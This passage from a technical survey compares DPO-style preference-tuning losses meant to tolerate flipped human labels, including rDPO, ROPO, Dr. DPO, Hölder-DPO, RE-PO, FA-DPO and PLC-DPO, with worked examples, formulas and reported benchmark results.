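This is ordinary IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε. It has a finite target on every pair, and overestimating the flip rate only makes that target larger. Chowdhury and colleagues tested uncorrected IPO as a baseline but didn't report results for the corrected version. The correction suits the hinge loss less well. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected hinge loss is no longer convex, so it can have several separate low points, whereas the corrected logistic and squared losses remain convex in the model's prediction.

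### What flips cost in data

Removing the bias doesn't restore the information that flips destroy. Chowdhury and colleagues measure the loss for log-linear policies, a simplified kind of language model in which training adjusts only the weights of the last layer. With n pairs and d parameters, they prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of the order of

1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

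Here γ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid over the margins the model can reach. The result holds with high probability and requires the responses to vary enough to determine every parameter. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for plain DPO on clean data, which the paper describes as the first of its kind.

To get the same guarantee from noisy labels as from clean ones, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs:

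| Flip rate | Pairs needed, relative to clean data | Clean equivalent of 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 36,000 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 25 | 4,000 |

With a 20% flip rate, the gap between votes for and against the better response shrinks to 0.6 of its true size, from 80 points to 48 in the running example. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring the smaller gap with the same relative precision takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels.

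These multiples describe how a guarantee scales, and estimating a particular preference can require a larger multiple. In the running example, recovering the 90% with the same precision takes about 5.9 times as many labels, because individual votes also vary more around 74% than around 90%. The bound is weaker for full neural networks, where it includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data. Im and Li analyse a finite number of training steps instead of assuming that training converges. Their guarantees cover a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, and they describe how generalisation decays as the noise rate rises.

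On small datasets, the corrected loss can become much less accurate as the flip rate rises. Natarajan and colleagues tested their corrected logistic loss on 270 heart-disease records, split into training and test data. It classified 83.0% of test cases correctly when 20% of the labels in each class were flipped, but only 57.0% when 40% were. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, all 270 records with 40% flips would be worth only about 11 clean records.

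### When the assumed rate is wrong

So far ε has matched the true flip rate η. In general, rDPO fits a recorded preference q with

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

and this can exceed 1. The running example has q = 0.74 and a true flip rate of 20%:

| Assumed rate ε | Preference that rDPO aims for | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
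| 0.3 | 1.10 | no finite value |

Underestimating the flip rate is fairly safe, because rDPO then falls somewhere between plain DPO and the right answer. Overestimating it is much more dangerous, because it can set an impossible target, such as a probability of 1.1, and the margin then grows until training stops. This happens once ε reaches the share of recorded labels that favour the worse response, which is 26% here. For a 99% preference under the same 20% flip rate, that share is 20.6%, so an overestimate of less than one percentage point is enough. The most one-sided preferences therefore fail at the smallest overestimates, and they often include the rules that a developer cares about most.

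The noisy likelihood fails at the same point. With ε = 0.3, it can't predict a recorded preference rate above 70%, so it fits a rate of 74% best by making the margin as large as possible. But its upward push on the margin fades as the margin grows, whereas rDPO's average push in this example never drops below 0.1.

Natarajan and colleagues call their methods "fairly robust" to misjudged flip rates. They shifted the assumed rates by 0.1 to 0.4 and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy at the true rates, averaged over six datasets. Most of the ratios were close to 1. This is reassuring for classification, but accuracy only measures whether a prediction falls on the correct side of 50%. In the running example, every row of the table, including the last, has the same accuracy. Preference tuning also depends on the size of the margin, so the result is little evidence that rDPO is safe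 with a bad estimate.

In practice, both groups treat ε as a setting to tune. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) optimises the correction's parameters in its analysis of classifiers, with the true flip rates as one possible choice. As with cDPO, the tuned value isn't an estimate of the noise.

A single ε also assumes that the noise is uniform. If flips average 20% and ε is set to match, rDPO can still go wrong on pairs with a different flip rate. At a flip rate of 60%, the 90% preference is recorded as 42%, and rDPO adjusts it to 37%, which strengthens the wrong preference. At a flip rate of 5%, it is recorded as 86% and adjusted to 110%, which removes the limit on the margin.

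### The 2024 experiments

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO mainly on writing positive film reviews. They took the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of IMDb reviews and had GPT-2 large, already a small model at the time, write four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier's scores for the continuations served as the true reward. They kept only pairs of continuations whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped each preference label with a probability of 40%, and trained on 10,000 of these pairs.

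| Method | Mean reward after training |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| PPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 |
| cPPO | 0.87 |
| rPPO | 0.94 |

The PPO rows use proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, with a separate reward model. cPPO trains that reward model with the smoothed loss, and rPPO trains it with the corrected loss. From the first checkpoint, at 200 steps, rDPO matched DPO trained on clean labels, while DPO trained on noisy labels fell from 0.93 to 0.72 and then rose to 0.88. The correction recovered most of what PPO lost to label noise, but not all of it.

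rDPO clearly succeeded here, under conditions that suit it very well. The noise was uniform by design. The classifier's scores decided each winner and the filter removed close calls, so every label against the winner was an error and it was right to keep widening the margin. Training lasted 1,000 steps with 16 pairs each, fewer than two passes over the data, which left little time to memorise flips. The experiment shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, even at a flip rate where it theoretically needs 25 times as much data, but it doesn't test the correction on mixed preferences.

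Their second test used HH-RLHF without added flips. They tried ε from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With GPT-2 large, rDPO raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 24.3% over the starting model, compared with 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for cDPO. With the larger Llama 2 7B, the improvements were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%. Llama 2 13B Chat judged the GPT-2 responses, and GPT-4 judged the Llama 2 responses. The methods ranked the same with both models, but without known flips it's hard to say how much of rDPO's lead came from correcting errors and how much from pushing harder towards the labelled preferences.

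### The unbiased losses of 2026

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* proposes two more losses, URM for reward models and UDPO for direct training. Both have the form

−log[(e^m + a)/(e^m + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε)

with the gap between reward scores in place of m for URM. The paper derives this by working out how flips distort the best-fitting model and reversing the distortion. The result is the noisy likelihood again. Multiplying the fraction inside the logarithm by 1 − ε turns it into (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), which changes the loss only by a constant. So the new "unbiased" losses are the ones that Chowdhury and colleagues call biased, and the disagreement is only about terminology.

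The paper contributes an analysis of this loss and a much broader set of tests. One of its main claims is that setting ε too high is harmless, which seems to contradict the breaking point described above. The conclusions differ because the paper assumes the true preference is 100% for every pair, so an unlimited margin is always correct and too high an ε can't push the margin too far. If the true preference is 90%, an assumed rate of 30% sends the margin towards infinity, as it does for rDPO, although the push weakens as the margin grows.

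The experiments rely on this tolerance because they use values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for a, which correspond to assumed flip rates of 29%, 38% and 44%, even for data with no added flips. The models were Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 1.7B, trained on HH-RLHF dialogues and Reddit summaries with 0, 20 or 40% added flips. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model. The table gives the win rates averaged over the six combinations of dataset and flip rate.

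| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| cDPO | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| IPO | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| rDPO | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| UDPO | 85.9% | 79.4% |

rDPO's large lead over DPO is useful independent support for the 2024 results, since this paper had no stake in rDPO doing well. UDPO's lead over rDPO is much less consistent. With 40% added flips, it was 4.9 points ahead on dialogue with Qwen, but 0.1 points behind on summaries with Llama. Dr.DPO, another robust variant of DPO, came closer than rDPO to UDPO on both averages, at 85.3% and 76.6%.

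The corrections differed more for reward models. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses from the starting model, and that pick was compared with the starting model's default response. With Llama, the average win rate was 75.5% for the uncorrected loss, 75.7% for rDPO's correction and 79.4% for URM. In a reinforcement learning test with Qwen on dialogue, URM also raised the final win rate from 48.5% to 56.5% at 40% added flips.

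UDPO also did better than rDPO when closer pairs were more likely to be flipped, with a win rate of 68.0% compared with 63.7% at an average flip rate of 40%. In a small check on 100 prompts with 40% uniform flips, three human judges gave UDPO a win rate of 67.6% and DPO 62.6%. With GPT-5 as the judge, the gap was nine points instead of five, so the automatic comparisons may overstate the benefit somewhat.

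The paper recommends using a = 0.8 and rescaling the loss so that its largest gradient weight is 1. Without rescaling, the largest weight at this setting is about 0.06. The rescaled weight is close to 4σ(m)σ(−m), which is largest when the model scores the two responses nearly equally and shrinks when it strongly favours either one. If one response is recorded as preferred more than about 56% of the time, the best-fitting margin at this value of a is infinite, so the loss no longer estimates how strong the preference is. It trains the model to predict which response usually wins, and limits the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability.

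## Losses that limit the pull of suspicious pairs

cDPO and rDPO apply one rule to the whole dataset and still give the most weight to labels that contradict the model. Another group of losses reduces the influence of those labels without requiring the flip rate.

Plain DPO weights each pair by σ(−m), and once the model has learned something, flipped pairs are concentrated among those with high weights. In the running example, suppose the model has reached the correct preference of 90%. Out of 100 recorded labels, the 74 for the better response each push the margin up with strength 0.1, for a total of 7.4. The 26 for the worse response each push it down with strength 0.9, for a total of 23.4. Training therefore lowers the margin until the two totals are equal, which happens when the model's preference is 74%.

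In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this concentration in a real training run. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with plain DPO for three passes over the data and tracked the share of each batch's gradient energy that came from the top 30% of pairs. That share rose during training, while accuracy on held-out preferences stagnated or fell.

### Symmetric losses

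Research on classification with noisy labels offers a simple condition for tolerating uniform noise. A loss is symmetric if the loss on a label and the loss on its opposite always add up to the same constant:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = C

With a flip rate of η, the average loss on a clean label becomes

(1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηC

If a loss's values at any margin and at its negative always add up to the same constant, randomly flipping a fraction η of the labels only scales the expected loss down and adds a constant. This doesn't move the minimum as long as η is below one half. The DPO loss doesn't meet this condition, because the sum is 1.39 at a margin of zero and grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction.

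The simplest symmetric loss for preference pairs is σ(−m), the probability that the model gives to the rejected response. Its gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same for a label and its opposite. In the running example, the 74 labels therefore outweigh the 26 at every margin, and training always pushes the model toward the majority label.

A loss that acts like a majority vote ignores how strong a preference is. It drives the model towards 100% whether the recorded preference is 51% or 99%. The loss tolerates noise in the sense that flips don't change this result, but even clean labels would drive the model towards 100% instead of the true preference. This is acceptable for a near-universal rule but much too strong for a mild preference about style.

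With this loss, the model also learns slowly from correct labels that contradict its current preference. The loss gives a pair a weight of 0.25 when the model is undecided, but only about 0.01 when the model gives the recorded winner a 1% chance, where plain DPO's weight is 0.99. This matters less at the start of DPO, because the model is then identical to its frozen copy and every margin is zero. Later, once the model has learned a general pattern, such as detailed answers being better, the loss gives little weight to pairs in which the short answer is rightly preferred, even though such exceptions can be the most useful pairs in the dataset.

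### ROPO

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, mixes the DPO loss with this symmetric loss and then filters the data. Its gradient weight is

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−m) · (1 + ασ(m))

where α sets how conservative the loss is and the fraction in front keeps the maximum weight near 1. The corresponding loss has α times as much of the symmetric part as of the DPO part. With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight peaks when the model gives the recorded winner a 46% chance. It falls to about a quarter of that peak for labels that the model finds almost impossible, so even these labels keep some influence.

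Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss in ROPO because it produces softer preferences, which they think could help protect minority views. The DPO term does keep the margin finite. In the running example, where the true preference is 90%, ROPO overshoots to about 96.5% and the symmetric loss alone overshoots to 100%, while plain DPO fits 74%.

Training alternates between fitting and filtering:

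1. Train the model on the current pairs with the mixed loss.
2. Rank the pairs by loss and discard the highest 20%.
3. For each discarded pair, sample new responses to the same prompt. Match them with the two original responses, treat the originals as better, and add the new pair with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat from the first step.

The hard cut in the second step follows from minimizing the overall loss. If each pair's weight is between 0 and 1 and the total weight is fixed, the loss is lowest when the pairs with the smallest losses get full weight and the rest get none. Neither training nor filtering can raise the overall loss, so alternating between them converges. Convergence doesn't establish that the discarded labels are wrong.

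A separate theorem shows why the symmetric part helps with filtering, which happens before the model has converged. For two pairs with true preferences of 60% and a flip rate of 30%, the DPO loss reliably ranks a flipped label above a clean one only if the model's probabilities are already within 4 percentage points of their final values. Under the symmetric loss, 50 points is close enough, because the final values are 0 and 1. The proof counts every label against the majority preference as noise, including honest minority verdicts.

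In a test on Reddit summaries with Llama 2 7B, 60% of the pairs in the top 20% by ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those in the top 20% by DPO loss. The other 40% of the pairs that ROPO would discard were therefore clean.

An ablation with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback separates the effects of the components. The figures are win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

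| Training | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

In this table, the loss accounts for more of the improvement than filtering does at both noise levels (3.7 points against 1.7 at 40% flips), although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. With no added flips, the loss alone does slightly worse than DPO.

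ROPO's advantage was much larger on Reddit summaries. With 20% added flips, Mistral trained with ROPO beat the dataset's preferred summaries 68.8% of the time after one epoch (one pass over the data) and 77.8% after three. DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% to 48.6% over the same epochs, which is consistent with memorising flips. But ROPO led by 16 points on this dataset even without added flips. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels are noisy, although the newly generated pairs could also explain some of the gap.

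### Dr. DPO

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, or distributionally robust DPO, which weights each pair relative to the others in its batch. The loss for a batch is

−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

and the gradient weight on a pair is

σ(−m) · σ(m)^(1/β′) / (average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

This weight is plain DPO's weight multiplied by a factor that exceeds 1 for labels that are more plausible under the model than is usual for the batch. A large β′ brings the factor close to 1 for every pair, so the method reduces to DPO.

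Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a 90% chance in three pairs of a four-pair batch and a 10% chance in the fourth, suspicious pair. Plain DPO weights the pairs 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the suspicious pair supplies 75% of the total weight. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 weights all four at 0.13, which reduces that share to 25%. At this setting, its weights are those of the symmetric loss, multiplied by the same number for every pair in the batch.

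Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimisation, which normally prepares a model for the worst distribution within some distance of its training data. Applied directly to the DPO loss, that approach would give more weight to high-loss pairs, including the flips. Dr. DPO's formula has the opposite sign. It equals the minimum, over all reweightings of the batch, of the weighted loss plus β′ times the reweighting's KL divergence from equal weights. The reweighting therefore favours pairs whose labels agree with the model's current ranking of the responses, which is why it suppresses flips. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the method's guarantee as a bound on a worst-case risk.

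When a model averages over comparable pairs, Dr. DPO with β′ above 1 multiplies the margin that plain DPO would fit by β′/(β′ − 1). With β′ at 1 or below, the margin has no finite target. With β′ = 2, the running example's margin doubles from 1.05 to 2.09, a preference of 89%. This is close to the true preference only by coincidence, since a 99% preference under the same noise gets a margin of 2.70 instead of the true 4.6. Halving β in plain DPO would have the same effect on both margins. Any advantage over plain DPO with a well-tuned β must therefore come from pairs that the model fits individually.

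Liu and colleagues compared Dr. DPO with plain DPO on four base models, using safety preferences with no added label flips and β′ = 1. Dr. DPO's win rate was 10 to 13 points higher on every model.

### Hölder-DPO

A stricter aim is to make a flipped label's pull shrink to zero as the label becomes more implausible. Statisticians call an estimator with this property redescending. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, which was designed to have it.

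They start from the fact that minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the distribution of recorded labels and the model's probabilities σ(m). KL divergence is very sensitive to contamination, because a label that the model considers nearly impossible has an enormous loss. They replace it with the Hölder divergence, a family with a setting γ that includes KL divergence at γ = 0. One member of the family gives the loss

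γA − (1 + γ) · (average of σ(m)^γ)

where A depends only on the model's own probabilities. The recorded labels enter through the second term, and the strength of a label's pull is proportional to

σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)

The factor σ(m)^γ makes the difference, because it shrinks to zero as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong.

The proof uses the influence function, which measures how quickly the trained parameters change when a small share of flipped labels enters a clean dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues show that Hölder-DPO's influence goes to zero for the most extreme flips, provided that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and don't change too abruptly. They also show that the influence does not go to zero for DPO, IPO, cDPO or rDPO.

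Their claim that no earlier method is redescending is too strong, because the weights in the noisy likelihood and the plain symmetric loss fall to zero in the same way. They also place Dr. DPO with the methods whose influence settles above zero. This holds if every pair in the average is an equally extreme flip, because the extra factor in Dr. DPO's formula then cancels. If the batch also contains clean pairs, the weight of one extreme flip goes to zero.

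The guarantee is also less informative for a dataset with 30% flips, because the influence function approximates the effect of a small share of flips, and the error grows with the square of that share. The limit applies to labels that would have almost no probability under the correct model, whereas a flip between two similar responses would have a fairly high probability.

Hölder-DPO can also find wrong labels. After training, σ(m) scores how likely each recorded label is to be clean, without needing gradients. The method also estimates the overall flip rate from the noisy data, without a clean validation set. Both uses assume that the correct model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero. With γ = 1, the average of σ(m)^γ over flipped labels is 0.02 for 99% preferences, which fits the assumption well. The average rises to 0.18 for 90% preferences and 0.5 for even ones, so the assumption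 fails when preferences are close to even.

Fujisawa and colleagues report accurately detecting flipped labels in datasets where the flips were known. They also found substantial label noise in HH-RLHF, and removing the pairs with suspected labels improved several alignment methods. This is good evidence that the removed pairs were harmful on average, but removing pairs with tied or poor responses could have the same effect even if they weren't mislabelled.

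### Capping the pull

R3M, a 2024 method by Bukharin and colleagues, limits a suspicious pair's pull without reducing it to zero. As Luo and colleagues describe it, R3M adds a separate correction to the margin of each comparison and penalises the correction's absolute size. On the margin scale, the loss is

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

where δ is the correction for that pair and λ is the price per unit. Most corrections stay at exactly zero, because a pair only justifies one if its DPO weight exceeds λ. For such a pair, the best δ raises the margin until the weight has dropped to λ. R3M's gradient weight is therefore the smaller of σ(−m) and λ.

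The table compares the weight each loss gives a pair. Each column corresponds to one probability the model assigns to the recorded winner, and each row is scaled so that the weight is 1 when the model is undecided.

| Loss | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
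| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Symmetric loss, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2, label term only | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

R3M's corrections could also identify suspicious labels, but the theory behind them requires the share of wrong labels to approach zero as the dataset grows, which is unrealistic for preference data. Luo and colleagues tested the same kind of correction in a simulated linear model where flips occurred only on clear-cut comparisons. It caught 99% of the flips but also flagged 35% of the clean comparisons, so only 19% of its flags were right. Luo and colleagues were comparing it with a method of their own, though they tuned every method on the same clean validation data.

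CompassDPO, which Liu and colleagues called wDPO in its first version, adjusts the loss in two steps. Starting after 30% of training, the first step finds the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes their loss with the loss on the opposite label, up to a fixed budget. This partly reverses the label, so the method also borrows from label correction. The second step moves losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way back to that threshold, and moves them further when the batch has many negative margins. Used alone, the second step improved results more than the first.

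Liu and colleagues tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF with Pythia-2.8B, flipping a share of the training labels at random. The first figure in each cell is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen response. The second is the share of responses to 798 test prompts that the safety classifier MD-Judge labelled unsafe.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
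|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 / 57.1 | 45.1 / 60.8 | 43.2 / 66.3 | 41.8 / 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 / 60.3 | 44.4 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 67.0 | 42.7 / 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 / 57.8 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 43.0 / 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 / 17.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 / 13.0 | 58.2 / 17.0 | 56.5 / 18.9 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

Dr. DPO and CompassDPO score far above plain DPO at every noise level, but most of their lead exists without added flips. As added flips rise from 0 to 30%, CompassDPO's win rate falls by 4.8 points and DPO's by only 2.4. But DPO had gained less over the untrained model, which scored 40.2%, so 30% flips erased about 60% of its gain, compared with about 24% of CompassDPO's. The results support both methods as better ways to train on this dataset, and more weakly as ways to recover from flips.

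### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A label that strongly contradicts the model may be a flip, or it may be a correct label that the model has not yet learned from. Every loss in the table above depends only on the margin, so it treats the two cases identically.

Some of this ambiguity would remain even if the model were perfect. Luo and colleagues consider someone who knows the true preference for a pair, sees one label and must decide whether it was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is 10% for a 90% preference and 40% for a 60% preference. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of the order of log n. For 100,000 pairs, log n is about 11.5, which corresponds to a preference of 99.999%.

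The running example has the same problem at a 20% flip rate. Of the 26 labels in 100 that favour the worse response, 18 are flips and 8 are honest minority verdicts. Another 2 flips favour the better response and look normal. For a 60% preference, 44 labels in 100 favour the worse response and only 12 of those are flips, so a loss that suppresses all 44 mostly suppresses real disagreement.

Using Llama 3.2 3B, Liu and colleagues compared CompassDPO's partial adjustment for suspicious, high-loss pairs with removing those pairs from each update. Removing them made the model slightly safer, but the model also refused more harmless requests and scored lower on MT-Bench and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At least some of the high-loss pairs were therefore useful for training.

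### Flips that follow a pattern

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes GAPO, which treats a fragile margin, rather than a negative one, as the warning sign. For each batch, GAPO computes the small parameter change that would most reduce the average margin, applies it temporarily and records how far each pair's margin drops. Pairs with a large drop get less weight in the real update. The extra calculations roughly double the time per training step.

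GAPO's weights are an informative but weak signal of which labels are flipped. With 20% random flips, the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights was 30.1% flipped and about 70% clean by the end of the first epoch, while the fifth with the highest weights was 16.9% flipped.

Cho and colleagues also tested label noise that depends on response length. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with labels flipped so that the errors taught the model to prefer shorter responses. The table gives accuracy on test preferences.

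| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

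Under random noise, Dr. DPO beats DPO at every flip rate. Under length-dependent noise, it falls below DPO once 20% of labels are flipped, and its accuracy drops below the 50% expected from guessing. DPO's accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the flip rate rises, so differences of a point or two probably mean little, but a gap of five to seven points is more likely to be meaningful.

Symmetric losses tolerate noise only if fewer than half of the labels are flipped on each kind of pair. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs, and every flipped label falls on one of those pairs. If 30% of all labels are flipped, then 60% of the labels on those pairs are wrong, and a majority vote picks the worse response.

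Dr. DPO's decline at 20% probably also stems from the model learning the labelling errors, which is easy when they all point in the same direction. A model that has learned to prefer short answers will assign low probability to correct labels that favour long ones. Dr. DPO then reduces the weight of those labels, while plain DPO gives them the most weight, which slows the drift toward short answers. GAPO holds up better at moderate flip rates, but at 40% it only ties with DPO, at 52.0%.

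## Working out which labels are wrong during training

Four recent methods try to separate flipped labels from hard but correct ones. They estimate how much to trust each pair's label, then weaken, cancel or reverse its effect on training. Like confidence-based relabelling, they correct individual pairs, but they need no judge because the confidence comes from the model being trained.

Three of the four build on the noisy likelihood. They replace its single flip rate with a reliability w that can differ between labels:

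P(recorded label) = wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)

At w = 1, the loss is the plain DPO loss. At w = 1/2, the probability is 50% whatever the margin, so the pair has no effect. At w = 0, the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. A label's reliability can't be determined from that label alone, so each method adds an assumption. RE-PO assumes all labels from one labeller are equally reliable, FA-DPO predicts reliability from features of the pair, and RW-DPO adds a penalty for treating a label as unreliable. PLC-DPO mixes losses instead of probabilities.

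### RE-PO: a reliability for each labeller

RE-PO, which Cao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables. The hidden variable is whether each label is right. Training alternates between two steps:

1. For each label, compute the probability t that it is right: t = wσ(m) / [wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)].
2. Train the model on −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m), and set each labeller's reliability w to the average t of their labels.

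In practice both steps run on small batches, and w is a moving average.

In the running example, the true preference is 90% and the labeller's true reliability is 80%, so of 100 labels from one labeller, 74 favour the better response and 26 favour the worse one. If the model already predicts the preference correctly but w starts too high, at 0.9, then t is 0.81/0.82 = 0.988 for each of the 74 labels and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 for each of the 26. The average of t over all 100 labels is 0.861, which becomes the new w. The next round gives 0.833, and later rounds settle at the correct 0.8. By then, t for a label favouring the worse response is 0.31, which matches the 8 honest verdicts among the 26.

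The gradient weight on a pair is t − σ(m). For one of those 26 labels it is 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21, the same as the noisy likelihood's weight in the earlier table. With the DPO loss, then, RE-PO has the same gradient as the noisy likelihood and adds a way to estimate each labeller's flip rate. For ordinary labellers, whose w is above one half, t is larger than σ(m), so the pair still pushes the model towards the recorded label, only more weakly. Cao and colleagues write that a low t turns training towards the opposite preference, but the formula doesn't support this for these labellers.

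Cao and colleagues prove that these updates recover each labeller's true reliability, but the proof requires the model's probabilities to be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the model has fitted the noisy record and gives the better response a probability of 74%. Starting again from w = 0.9, the average t is 0.910, and further rounds move it towards 1. The labeller now looks perfectly reliable because the model has learned the labeller's errors. These 100 labels alone can't rule out perfect reliability, but other pairs can, for example if even a response that nearly everyone prefers is never chosen more than 80% of the time in the record.

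In tests with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO, IPO and two losses that use no frozen starting model, SimPO and CPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, rose by up to 7.0 percentage points. Cao and colleagues also report clear gains on MultiPref, a dataset with several labellers per pair. In the broader tests in *PLC-DPO*, RE-PO won an average of 49.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, which is no improvement. *PLC-DPO* proposes a competing method, but its result is still a reason not to expect the full seven-point gain elsewhere.

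### FA-DPO: predicting flips from the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that errors depend on what the labeller has to read. Their method, FA-DPO, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. It puts a separate flip probability ε into the noisy likelihood for each pair and predicts it with logistic regression, a weighted sum of features passed through the sigmoid. The features come in three kinds:

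- **Length.** The average length of the two responses and the difference between them, since long texts are more tiring to judge.
- **Perplexity.** The average log-probability that the model gives the responses, and the gap between them. Text that the model finds improbable is often hard for people too.
- **Reward.** The average of the two implicit DPO scores, and the size of the gap.

After a warm-up in which the language model learns general patterns, training fits the flip predictor and then alternates between the two.

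Unlike a single global flip rate, a separate rate for each pair can correct for labels that are mostly wrong. When 60% of a pair's labels are flipped, rDPO with ε = 0.2 strengthens the wrong preference, while FA-DPO with ε = 0.6 recovers the true 90% preference because its gradient weight changes sign once ε passes 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the pair drops out of training.

FA-DPO is guaranteed to learn what it would have learned from clean labels, provided the predicted flip rates are accurate. Accurate prediction is difficult when labellers favour longer responses, which is a common bias. Xu and colleagues designed the features used for prediction to stay the same when the two responses are swapped, which is sensible because the order is arbitrary. But these labellers err mainly when the longer response is worse. The length features can show that two responses differ greatly in length, but not which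 is better. A pair where the bias causes an error can therefore get the same predicted flip rate, ε, as a pair where it happens to give the right answer.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO*, from August 2026, adds a state for pairs with no clear winner. Plain DPO runs for the first 7% of training. After that, each pair goes through four steps:

1. Subtract the running average of recent margins from the pair's margin and divide by their standard deviation. Call the result z.
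2. Score the three states. A high z favours "clean", a low z favours "flipped", and a z near zero favours "tied". A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. Mix three losses in these shares: the DPO loss for clean, the DPO loss on the opposite label for flipped, and for tied log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero.
4. Blend the mixture with plain DPO, giving the mixture up to 85% of the weight when one state dominates.

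Training makes most margins positive, so the first step can give a pair a negative z merely because its margin is below average. Suppose the average margin and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and a pair has m = 0. Then z = −1. If the three states start out equally likely, the main settings give "flipped" a share of 91%, and the blended loss pushes the model against the label even though the model favoured neither response.

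The main results cover 57 combinations of training dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, and its worst single result was 41.2%. The next-best method, listed as rDPO, averaged 55.5%. The paper cites a 2024 study of length bias as the source of rDPO, so it may be a different method with the same abbreviation.

| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO | "rDPO" |
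|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7% | 59.6% | 48.0% | 45.4% |
| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3% | 39.0% | 50.4% | 78.9% |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6% | 34.6% | 49.9% | 49.2% |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% | 48.1% |

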